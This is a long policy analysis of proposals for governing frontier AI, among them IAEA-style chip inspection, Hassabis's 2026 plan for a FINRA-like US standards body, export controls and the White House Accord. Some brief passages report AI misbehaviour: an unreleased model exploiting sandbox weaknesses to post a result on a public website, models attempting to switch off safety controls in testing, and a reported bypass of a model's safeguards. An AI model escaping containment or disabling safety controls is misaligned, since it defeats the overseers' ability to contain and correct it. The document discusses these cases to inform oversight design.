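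Access to chips could also give countries a reason to sign. The NPT forbids its members to supply nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons unless the material is under IAEA safeguards. Chip-producing countries could likewise sell only to buyers who accept inspection. This would work better on countries that import their chips than on the United States, which would set the conditions, or on China if it came to make enough good chips of its own.

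Another objection is that people can copy a model's weights. Stealing plutonium leaves the owner with less of it, so the accounts no longer balance, whereas copying a model leaves the original in place and the inspector's count of chips correct. A thief also avoids the training run, which is the easiest stage to observe.

Running a model for millions of people takes thousands of chips, so large-scale use would still be visible, but a terrorist group or a team of hackers may need only a few copies. Baker and colleagues accept that small-scale use could be dangerous and that most of their methods would miss it. Developers could encrypt the weights so that only approved chips could run them, but the secure hardware this requires is not yet ready. A monitor is more likely to delay the spread of dangerous abilities than to prevent it, though the delay could be valuable if governments used it to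 prepare defences.

A third worry is that inspection would expose secrets. Google would not want a rival's government to see its training methods, and no army would want foreigners in a data centre that handled intelligence. The IAEA has faced both problems. Its Statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets they learn at work, and its full safeguards agreements let a state withdraw material from inspection for certain military uses, such as submarine reactors.

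Technology could protect trade secrets better than a promise from inspectors. Some chips have a feature called Confidential Computing, which is meant to let one party test another's data without seeing it. The monitor might receive only a "pass" or a "fail". Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit, though Baker and colleagues expect skilled attackers could defeat current versions. Inspectors could also examine less hardware. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that they visit only the largest clusters and examine a random selection of chips or racks, to check for tampering with the remote monitoring equipment.

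Military secrets are more difficult. Exempting military data centres would make a treaty easier to sign but much less useful, because a country could move its most dangerous work into them. Cold War arms control offers some encouragement. The Soviet Union long refused on-site inspections, so the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and intelligence, but the two superpowers later even told each other where their nuclear bases were. However, the satellites that can count missile silos can't see what a data centre is computing.

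### What governments built instead

Governments have mostly set up national institutes to test AI models. Britain, the United States, Japan and Canada were among the first to create them after the Bletchley summit. Some have since dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and America's became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

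The institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, one of the two countries that an AI monitor would most need to cover, was not a founding member. In December 2025 the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

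The new name describes the work fairly well, since members compare ways of testing models and carry out joint exercises. The network has no treaty or inspectors, and it can't make a company hand over a model or a government open a data centre. Its members' access to unreleased models has depended largely on agreement with the developers. Chatham House notes that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to open their models to selected researchers for safety work, but doubts how much such promises are worth without regulation.

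*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes trial inspections of data centres, and suggests that the institutes' network and the AI summits could eventually lead to an International AI Agency with its own inspectors. The institutes would supply staff who know how to test models but have much less experience of counting chips or searching for hidden data centres. Judging by nuclear precedent, that work would be a large part of the agency's job.

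No international body today has the right to inspect AI developers as the IAEA inspects nuclear sites. The AI dialogue between the United States and China, and an AI organisation that China has proposed, might one day lead to such a right, but neither is an inspectorate.

The European Union has the nearest equivalent. Its AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and request access to them, including their source code. The Act allows the Commission to enforce these rules from August 2026, and a company that refuses can face a fine. But the rules apply to models that companies put on the European market, and the Act excludes military systems. The Commission could examine a version of Gemini on sale in Europe, but it could not use these powers to search for a secret training run in another country.

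## The July 2026 plan for a US-led standards body

Hassabis's most detailed proposal relies on access to a large market, as the EU's AI Act does. In his essay of 14 July 2026, he suggested that the United States create a Standards Body to test frontier models before release. Developers would take part voluntarily at first but might later have to pass the tests to deploy a model in America. He had been preparing the plan for months and decided to publish it after Anthropic's Mythos model raised concerns about AI-assisted hacking, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*. He thought the plan was compatible with what Amodei and Altman had suggested, but said "we needed something concrete rather than abstract".

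The plan is more concrete than his earlier calls, but he wrote most of it in the conditional. How much it would require of anyone therefore depends on the wording of each clause.

### The wording of each clause

Hassabis writes that the United States "could establish" the standards body because of its economic and technical standing. It would be either a public-private partnership under federal oversight or a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA. He does not say whether Congress would pass a law, the president would sign an order or the companies would set it up themselves. The form matters because a company can leave a voluntary partnership, whereas FINRA can compel its members.

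The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, whose developers publish their models for others to run and modify. The essay does not specify the number of seats or who would fill them. Hassabis went further in his interview with Axios, saying that independent members should hold a majority. He had in mind winners of the Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science, alongside people from industry, government and open-source AI. He also hoped the body would be working "before year-end", a target that is not in the essay.

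Funding would "likely mostly come from industry" and would pay for excellent staff and a great deal of computing power. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, estimates that a high-quality AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, so a hundred would cost about $100 million a year before any spending on computing power. Hassabis gives no budget and no formula for dividing the cost.

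Since the body would keep updating the benchmarks that define a frontier model, the threshold could rise as the best models improve. A model that is dangerous today would then become exempt once better ones appeared, because Hassabis exempts every model below the frontier. He told Axios that within 18 months open-source models could have today's hacking abilities, along with far more serious biological and nuclear ones. His scheme might by then exempt some of those models. A threshold tied to particular dangers would avoid this. Google's June white paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), proposes such a threshold, based on whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

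Companies with frontier models would be "encouraged" to follow good practice by publishing model cards (technical details of a model), protecting their systems from intruders, vetting key staff and funding safety research. The essay describes no consequence for companies that did not.

Companies would also "voluntarily" share each model with the standards body "up to 30 days before release". That sets a maximum, so a company that handed over its model two days before launch would still comply. Kahn (2026) reported the period in *A FINRA for AI?* as at least 30 days, which would be a much stricter rule than Hassabis wrote.

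The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and other serious dangers. For AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, testers could look for deception and attempts to bypass safety controls. They would also check that developers watermark AI-generated images and that people can read a model's reasoning. The body would update the tests "perhaps quarterly" and would at first consult the companies when developing them. Later it should write its own tests and keep them secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass them without making it safer.

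Hassabis writes that "formalisation could quickly follow" once the tests had proved "effective and robust". A frontier model would then have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market, which is the most demanding part of the plan. However, he does not say who would judge whether the tests were good enough, and a company that disliked them could keep arguing that they were not. Kahn reports that Bengio told reporters he understood the pragmatic case for starting voluntarily but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules.

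The body's work could also be "ratcheted up", including by "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". Hassabis does not say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, or on what evidence. The body would coordinate the slowdown rather than order it, so any company could decline. Rivals who agreed to slow down might also break competition law, so Thomas wants Congress to create an exception for cooperation on safety. An American body could keep a foreign model out of the US market, but it could not slow the model's development abroad. In January Hassabis had said that a pause would be no use unless the whole world agreed. He does not explain in the essay how a slowdown led by one country would meet that condition.

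### How FINRA works and what the plan copies

FINRA writes and enforces the rules for American securities brokers. It also licenses them, watches daily trading for manipulation and insider dealing, and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). FINRA is a private non-profit, but membership is compulsory and its rules have the force of law. A broker who loses a case can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA, and then to a federal court.

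The SEC can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of FINRA and any other self-regulatory organisation it supervises, although Thomas says it seldom edits them. American constitutional law limits how far Congress can give public power to private bodies, so their rules cannot take effect without government approval. An AI body that controlled entry to the US market through its tests would probably need a supervisor with similar powers.

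| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal law lets the SEC delegate powers to such bodies and oversee them | No law named |
| Membership | Compulsory | Voluntary at first; later, frontier models might have to pass tests to enter the US market |
| Money | Members' fees | Mostly from industry, with no formula |
| Supervisor | The SEC | Federal oversight by an unnamed agency |
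| Board | 12 public and 10 industry governors | Independent experts and open-source representatives, with no numbers |
| Penalties and appeals | Fines, with appeals to the SEC and the courts | None described |

Hassabis copies FINRA's industry funding and the general idea of federal supervision, but leaves open most of the powers that make brokers obey FINRA. Thomas thinks compulsory membership and binding rules would need an act of Congress. Until then, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, and federal agencies could buy AI only from companies that met the approved standards.

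Thomas had already proposed an AI body similar to FINRA in April, and Google's June white paper proposed one called a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. If a government now creates an AI body like FINRA, the resemblance alone will not show that it got the idea from Hassabis.

Google's version answers some questions that the essay leaves open. It names the Commerce, Treasury and Energy departments as possible supervisors. Until officials or the FARO devised a test of capability, any company that had trained a model with 10²⁶ arithmetic operations could be a member. Independent auditors would check each year whether companies were following their own published safety rules, and later whether they met common standards. But Walker (2026) described these audits as "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Google's announcement of the paper.

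### One model from benchmark to release

Before a company releases a model, someone must run the benchmarks that show whether it is a frontier model. Hassabis would have the standards body choose these benchmarks, but he does not say who runs them or when. If the company runs them, it could wait until just before launch. A company that has never built a frontier model has a further excuse to wait, because it does not count as a Frontier Lab until somebody runs the tests.

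In March the company's engineers begin using the model to write code and run experiments. The essay has no rule about internal use. The 30-day period runs up to release, and the later requirement applies to deployment in the US market. A model can do damage before anyone sells it. Kahn describes an unreleased OpenAI model that spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, so that it could post a result on a public website. Thomas would also require developers to test models meant only for their own use.

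On 1 April the company shares the model. Hassabis does not say whether testers would get the weights or could only send the model questions. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies now grant access at their discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. They propose writing access into the same multi-year agreements as the companies' funding, and extending it to unreleased internal systems.

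By mid-April the testers have found that the model refuses to help with biological weapons but is good at finding software flaws, and that it tries to switch off a safety control in 3 of 100 trials. The essay sets no pass mark and does not say whether one bad result outweighs several good ones. The failure rate is also uncertain, since by the usual statistical standard three failures in 100 trials are compatible with a true rate from under 1% to more than 8%. Nguyen and colleagues warn that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and that testers often do not report such uncertainty.

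Hassabis does not say whether the testers, the board or the federal supervisor would decide if the model has failed, and he offers the company no appeal. The company could release a failed model anyway in the voluntary period, but could not lawfully deploy it in America in the compulsory period. Hassabis mentions no penalty for breaking that rule, and he does not say what happens if the tests are unfinished on 1 May. Thomas calls enforcement the least developed part of the proposals so far. He would separate the enforcement staff from the people who design the tests, and settle most disputes by having the developer fix the problem.

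If the company retrains the model and returns with a new version on 28 April, it is unclear whether another 30-day period should begin. The same question would arise with every update after release. Google's white paper proposes that developers vouch for their compliance before releasing a "materially new" model, but it doesn't define the phrase. Nguyen and colleagues suggest certifying a company's procedures and monitoring its models continuously, because a certificate for one version soon goes out of date.

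After release, the company would work with the body on "any critical post-release vulnerabilities". The body would have no stated power to withdraw the model, and nobody could withdraw it if the company had published the weights. The essay also does not say whether the public would see the test results.

Hassabis's essay arguably did not have to settle all of this, because the body could decide much of it itself. Experts could choose pass marks and define what counts as an update after the body opened. But the founders would have to decide earlier whether it could examine internal models and who could block a release, because those powers would have to be in its charter or in the law behind it.

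### How the plan differs from the earlier calls

The essay does not mention the IPCC, CERN or the IAEA. It puts checking AI systems first, whereas Hassabis had put it last in 2023. The change makes sense if models can already help hackers, because testers can examine a particular model without waiting for scientists to agree about AI in general. Little remains of joint research beyond a wish to bring "the best minds together".

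The Standards Body most resembles the organisation that Ho and colleagues proposed to set international safety standards. That organisation might also have kept uncertified AI out of its members' markets. Ho and colleagues envisaged an agreement between states, whereas Hassabis starts with one country.

He says little about what would come afterwards. The American effort would be "a strong starting point" for international standards and would "ideally" "spur the international community to reach a consensus", but he gives no members, treaty or date for this stage. Google's white paper is more specific. It proposes that other governments sign agreements to automatically treat models verified by the FARO as verified in their own countries.

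Hassabis has continued to promote the plan since giving up the daily running of Google DeepMind, according to Cyprus Mail. He has reportedly made a comparison with the IAEA in private talks, but that report is second-hand, and the comparison does not appear in the essay or in the published parts of his interviews with Axios and Bloomberg. If he did make it, it shows that he still hopes for an international monitor, but a body that tests only submitted models would not find a hidden data centre.

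According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wants an aviation-style federal agency that could block model releases from its first day. Altman wants a US-led international forum that would certify both countries and companies, and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply. Hassabis's body would be easier to start than either because it could begin with the consent of a few companies. For the same reason, it would at first be weaker than Amodei's agency and lack the foreign members that Altman's forum would need from the beginning.

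### Whether the industry would control the body

Many critics doubt that a body can police the companies that pay for it, and FINRA's record gives them some reason. Elizabeth Warren, a US senator, has accused it of favouring brokers over investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. Kahn reports that FINRA gained the power to label risky brokers as "restricted" but applied the label to none in the first year, although SLCG, a consultancy that advises securities litigation firms, thought that at least 13 firms deserved it.

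Nguyen and colleagues see a closer parallel in credit-rating agencies, which collected fees from the issuers whose securities they rated. During the 2008 financial crisis, that arrangement damaged public trust. An AI tester that depended on a few laboratories would have a similar reason to avoid upsetting them.

Strict rules could also protect the largest companies from competition. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification, while a start-up would find it much harder. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* notes that Hassabis avoids this accusation by exempting models below the frontier. The exemption is a good answer for most start-ups, but it does not help a small company that builds its first frontier model, and it does not stop the body from treating the largest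 laboratories too gently.

The independent majority that Hassabis described to Axios would help more, if it stayed independent. Thomas proposes that all developers elect the industry's board members, so that no company owns a seat, and that each new independent member need the support of both sides. He would also fund the body through a charge on computing providers, to make it less dependent on any one laboratory. He expects companies to want their rivals tested, because each rule burdens some of them more than others. That seems plausible when two laboratories are in dispute, but less so when all of them dislike a rule.

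Nguyen and colleagues would go further and bar industry from funding the people who define "safe". Companies would pay for shared testing tools, but independent institutions would do the testing. This would be a stronger protection than board seats, though someone else would have to pay for the standards. Kevin Frazier raised the danger of capture with Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs. Walker said that the designers should learn from existing bodies about boards and incentives, but he did not name a safeguard that Google would insist on (Frazier and Walker, 2026, *Scaling Laws*, automatic transcript).

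Companies could also influence which dangers the body looked for. Hassabis's examples are hacking, weapons and loss of control. Nguyen and colleagues expect the public to distrust a body that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. Google replies that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with everyday uses of AI. A testing body would probably do better with a narrow remit, but a government that set one up would still have to address the harms outside it.

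### Whether the White House would control it

Federal supervision is meant to hold the industry accountable, but it also gives the president a way to influence the standards body. Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in Trump v. Slaughter. A president could therefore press the body's supervisor to reject a rule or to be lenient with a company he favoured.

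Thomas accepts that the supervisor will be political and relies on the board for independence. Only the board could remove its members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years. Courts could review disputes over the supervisor's changes to the rules. These protections would keep a hostile president from dismissing the board but not from obstructing it, because in Thomas's design the supervisor approves the rules and the budget and can veto board candidates.

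Gadinis prefers the way accountants set their standards. Professional bodies founded an international committee in London in 1973. In 2001 it was replaced by a board whose full-time members had cut their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation. Since 2009, a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but nothing else. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards. This is close to the international result Hassabis wants, and no single government controls the board. But replacing the first committee with an independent board took 28 years, and Hassabis expects AGI within a few years.

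A better defence of his plan is that the White House already intervenes without any such body. After the June export order, Anthropic had to negotiate for two and a half weeks with no established procedure. Hassabis told Bloomberg that dealing with the government "in an ad hoc fashion isn't very sustainable". Published rules and a right of appeal would give a company commitments to hold the government to, though they would not remove politics. The essay contains no promise of either, so its supporters would have to add them.

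### Why China or anyone else would comply

ITPro points out that the only reason Hassabis gives foreign developers to submit their models is that they could not otherwise deploy them in the United States. That might persuade a company with many American customers, but it gives the Chinese government no reason to accept American standards at home. China had called the month before for a global AI organisation open to all countries. Whether Chinese developers would take part already mattered in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Kahn describes as almost equal to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

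The United States could enforce a market rule without China's help. Under Thomas's scheme, American cloud companies and resellers could offer a foreign model only after the body had certified it. The federal supervisor would keep a register of approved models with published weights, and a business that deployed one would have to declare that it had not weakened the safeguards. A determined individual could still obtain an unapproved model, but Thomas thinks that is tolerable because businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk.

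He would not let foreign companies vote on the rules because they could not obtain the security clearances needed for sensitive tests. This restriction is reasonable for an American regulator, but awkward for one meant to set the world's standards. Nguyen and colleagues expect even the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan to hesitate before accepting an American body funded by American companies, and would reserve seats for allied governments from the start.

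Asked a similar question, Walker said the United States could work on its own body and on international agreement in parallel. If the leading laboratories showed that common standards worked, other countries might sign up. There is some precedent in medicine, where, as Kahn notes, many national regulators rely heavily on US Food and Drug Administration decisions. They have reason to trust those decisions because the agency can refuse a drug, whereas Hassabis's body would at first have no power to refuse a model.

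Even a trusted American standard would cover only models that somebody wanted to deploy in America. A government could build a powerful model for its own armed forces without submitting it to anyone. Kahn considers this a serious gap because such a model could endanger people everywhere. Only an agreement between governments could close it, and the essay leaves that to the consensus Hassabis hopes will follow.

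## What governments did with the July 2026 plan

When Hassabis published his essay, the US government had already arranged to see some frontier models before release. Officials then reportedly worked on a regulator much like the one he proposed. But by October, the White House had chosen an agreement under which AI companies would mostly check themselves.

### The June order and the freeze on Anthropic's models

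President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026, six weeks before the essay. According to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, federal agencies led by the Treasury and two security departments had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask whether its model was a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide, using classified tests of the model's hacking abilities. If the model qualified, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together.

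The 30 days fell between the up to 90 days that a May draft would have allowed the government and the 14 that some industry officials wanted, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). At a hearing on 3 June, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called the final order "watered-down" and said that a purely voluntary regime would put banks and national security at risk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that only the deadline for setting up a clearinghouse for software flaws had changed, as FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) reported. His account is hard to reconcile with BGR's comparison, unless he had a different draft in mind.

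Hassabis also used "up to 30 days" in his essay. He probably took the figure from the published order, though it could have come from his private briefings. His period runs up to a model's release, whereas the order gives the government access before even the trusted partners. His tests would also cover biological threats and deception, while the NSA's would cover only hacking.

The order offers no basis for the second stage of his plan. Its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a government would need other legal powers to make the tests compulsory. Google also did not treat the order as a substitute for a regulator. In its June white paper, Google supported early government access to models with sensitive abilities and wanted its proposed regulator, the FARO, to complement that access.

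On 12 June, ten days after the administration signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The rule covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown cites press reports that another American company had told officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards. Users who did so could find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic could not quickly block only foreigners, so it disabled the models for everyone.

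According to DW, on 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the rule for Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Hoping to avoid similar treatment, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at launch to government-vetted partners. Axios reported that the company released the model publicly in the week before Hassabis's essay, after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department.

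For eighteen days, the government had used a letter to keep a model off the market, a power Hassabis's standards body would have only in its compulsory stage. But the letter's legal basis was doubtful. The department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill that would let the department regulate such use. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

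### The reported Treasury plan

On 17 July, three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the administration was considering an AI regulator modelled on FINRA. According to Kahn's summary of the story, Bessent had helped to develop the proposal, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. The SEC would supervise the new body, as it does FINRA.

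The work almost certainly began before Hassabis published, because officials could hardly have developed a proposal and got it to the chief of staff in three days. Kahn gives no start date, but Bessent had been active in AI policy for months. Mueller (2026) reported in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that Bessent had sought a larger role earlier in the year. Banks had warned that advanced models could leave critical infrastructure vulnerable, including the Federal Reserve systems that move money between banks. By mid-June Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, thought the Treasury had become too involved, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). These reports explain why the Treasury took an interest in AI, but not when it settled on FINRA as a model.

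So the essay probably did not start the Treasury's work, though Hassabis's earlier briefings may have contributed. Officials could also have found the idea in Thomas's April proposal or in Google's white paper, which Walker announced on 25 June. As a finance ministry, the Treasury might well have thought of a financial regulator on its own.

The choice of the SEC as supervisor is weak evidence that officials did some of the thinking themselves. Neither Google's white paper nor Hassabis's essay had proposed it, but officials may have copied FINRA's supervisor when they copied FINRA. Thomas thinks the SEC has unmatched experience of overseeing self-regulatory organisations but lacks the technical expertise and security-clearance arrangements to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats. He would build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's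 model-testing centre.

The essay may still have helped the proposal. Within a week, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Suleyman, who now runs its AI division, had endorsed Hassabis's idea. Altman and Elon Musk, who lead rival laboratories, each called it "thoughtful". David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has generally opposed regulating technology, thought it better than direct government regulation of frontier AI. Such reactions would have made it easier for officials to proceed, since they could expect less resistance from the industry. However, the reactions committed nobody, and it is easier to praise a framework before anyone has written the rules.

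The government also lacked stable leadership for its own testing. Chris Fall resigned as head of CAISI in July after about three months in the job. He gave no reason, but Kahn reported that some believed the centre had lost influence as agencies fought over who should lead on AI. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the post because he had once worked for Anthropic. A new standards body would have needed a federal partner with technical staff, and Hassabis assumed in his essay that one would be available.

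The Trump administration drafted an executive order that called for a self-regulatory organisation for companies that produce state-of-the-art models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. It circulated the draft internally, but the order had stalled by late August.

This is the closest any government is known to have come to adopting Hassabis's plan. A signed order could probably have started only the voluntary stage, but that was all Hassabis had asked for at first.

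### The Accord of 29 September

In September, Trump made clear that he opposed new rules. By mid-month he was saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). On 29 September he and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his preferred name for AI. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

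The Accord is one page long. As Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out, each company agreed to four layers of checks:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that prevent models from hacking or gaining access to systems they should not reach;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes any problems;
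- an independent external auditor who assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

All of this is voluntary, and a company that ignored the Accord would face no penalty under it. Trump described the approach as "self-policing". On legislation, the text says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. President Biden had brokered voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in July and September 2023. Three years later, the White House was using much the same method for far more powerful models.

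The table compares the Accord with Hassabis's essay and the June order.

| Feature | June order | Hassabis's essay | Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the checking? | Federal agencies | A standards body outside the companies | The company's own team and an external auditor |
| What do they examine? | A model's hacking abilities | A model's hacking and biological abilities, deception and other serious dangers | Whether the company's controls work |
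| When? | Up to 30 days before trusted partners receive the model | Up to 30 days before release | During training and deployment, with no set period before release |
| Who sets the standards? | The NSA and other agencies, through classified tests | The standards body | The signatories, at regular meetings |
| Who can stop a release? | Nobody, under this order | Nobody at first; later, a model would have to pass the tests to enter the US market | Nobody outside the company |
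| Can it become compulsory? | Not on the authority of the order's frontier-model section | Yes, once the tests have proved effective | Perhaps "over time", through legislation |
| What about other countries? | No role | A starting point for shared international standards | No role described |

The Accord and the essay differ most in what outsiders would examine. Hassabis wanted independent experts to test the model itself. Under the Accord, an auditor could confirm that a company's controls worked as intended without finding out whether the model could help someone build a weapon. If the controls were too weak, passing the audit might give people false confidence.

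The Accord goes further than the essay by applying controls during training. Several of the most worrying incidents of 2026 involved models that developers were still testing. The standards body Hassabis proposed would have missed those risks, whereas the Accord at least asks companies to watch for them.

The Accord resembles the first stage of Google's proposal, but without the regulator. The results of the Accord's checks stay largely inside the company. An independent committee of directors can restrain executives, particularly if its members understand the subject, but it is still part of the company whose model is being checked. The audit reports in Google's June white paper would also have been confidential, but they would have gone to the FARO, which could compare companies.

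The signatories' promise to "meet regularly to establish standards" is the closest thing in the Accord to a standards body. But the companies would write the standards themselves, without the independent majority that Hassabis wanted or a federal supervisor to approve the result. Crowell & Moring warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development. The Accord does not create the legal exception that Thomas wanted for such cooperation.

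There is little reason to credit Hassabis with the Accord. Internal controls and outside audits were common proposals by then, and states were already legislating on them. Illinois had passed a requirement for safety audits, and California was setting up a process to validate AI auditors. The Accord includes none of the more distinctive parts of his plan, which were a body modelled on FINRA, common tests for all frontier models and a route to compulsory rules for the US market.

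### The Super Intelligence Force and Congress

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The report is therefore due on 1 February 2027, a month after the date by which Hassabis had hoped the standards body would be running. Trump said the Force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, critical infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

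The Force's charter does not seem designed to prepare for a strong regulator. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that the Force would treat industry as the main manager of AI risk, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The Force will review how the government learns of hacks and other incidents, and recommend better responses under "existing authorities", meaning powers agencies already have. A compulsory standards body would need new powers. The charter also calls for preventing overregulation that could stifle innovation and competition.

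Supporters of Hassabis's plan could find some encouragement in the Force's members. They include Bessent and Wiles, who had reportedly developed and reviewed the FINRA-like proposal. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force. He chaired the SEC from May 2017 to December 2020, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, so he has supervised FINRA and is familiar with how it works. He told the Wall Street Journal that he expected "mechanisms developed in dialogue, just like there are in other industries". The administration could also extend the Force's work beyond 120 days or transfer its functions to a government agency.

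Clayton was less encouraging in a CNBC interview on 30 September, when he rejected a pause in developing more advanced models and argued that consumer-protection and product-liability laws could already deal with harm from AI (Asianet Newsable, *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*). He compared his approach with aviation, where he said America had promoted flying and safety at the same time. But American aviation safety depends on a regulator that can ground aircraft, and Clayton did not suggest giving anyone a similar power over AI models.

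Bessent's tone had also changed. According to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*, he called prominent AI leaders' warnings of existential risk alarmist and unhelpful in an interview that Axios published on 3 October. He also said that "the people at the labs" had to accept responsibility. He had not necessarily abandoned the July proposal, because a self-regulatory organisation also puts much of the responsibility on the industry. But FINRA's members answer to a supervisor and can lose their right to trade, whereas Bessent was asking the laboratories to police themselves without a supervisor or the threat of a similar penalty.

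Congress could create the standards body without waiting for the Force. Crowell & Moring says one relevant bill, the FRONTIER Act, shares many principles with the Accord and state laws, including internal risk management, strong corporate governance and independent third-party evaluation. The firm does not mention a standards body. Independent evaluators could do some of the work Hassabis had in mind, but unless they used common tests, a model might pass with one evaluator and fail with another. Such a law could therefore make parts of the Accord binding without carrying out his plan.

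### Responses from China and Europe

China had made a different proposal before Hassabis published his. After a meeting in June, it called for a global AI organisation open to all countries rather than one led by the United States, according to ITPro. In July, Kahn reports, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that he opposed domination of AI by any single country. He presented China as a champion of open-source models and offered Chinese technology and training to developing nations. He also used the speech to support China's push for a World AI Cooperation Organization.

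The Chinese proposal is clearer than Hassabis's about who belongs, since any country could join from the start. Kahn describes its purpose as mainly sharing technology and mentions no power to test models or inspect developers, which makes it more like the Collaborative that Ho and colleagues described in 2023 than an IAEA for AI. The proposal would also suit China, whose companies publish many of their models and would gain influence if other countries adopted them, much as an American standards body would suit the United States.

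A developing country might want to join both organisations, one for access to technology and the other for assurance that models are safe. But China's organisation and Washington are unlikely to accept each other's test results automatically. Hassabis's hope that an American start would lead to an international consensus looks harder to fulfil now that China has its own project.

The United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI after Trump met Xi in September. Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

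The dialogue is between the two countries that matter most to any agreement on frontier AI. In principle they could also discuss military systems, which a rule about access to the American market would not cover. But an incident channel is mainly useful after something has gone wrong, whereas Hassabis wanted to find dangers before release. The two sides would have to agree on common tests, or at least on what counts as a dangerous result, before their talks could substitute for his standards body. Nothing connects the dialogue to his essay, and governments have long set up such channels for other dangerous technologies.

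Neither the British government nor the EU is known to have publicly endorsed Hassabis's plan. Britain already tests models through its AI Security Institute, so it would gain little from American tests unless the two countries shared results or recognised each other's findings. The EU has more to lose, because it would give up some of its control under the AI Act if it automatically accepted American certificates.

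Nguyen and colleagues expected American allies to be wary, and nothing since July has given those allies a reason to stop. If the United States had created the standards body, European governments could at least have asked for seats on its board or access to its results. The Accord has no such body for them to join, because its checks take place within individual companies. A European regulator that wanted an auditor's findings would have to ask the company or use its own legal powers.

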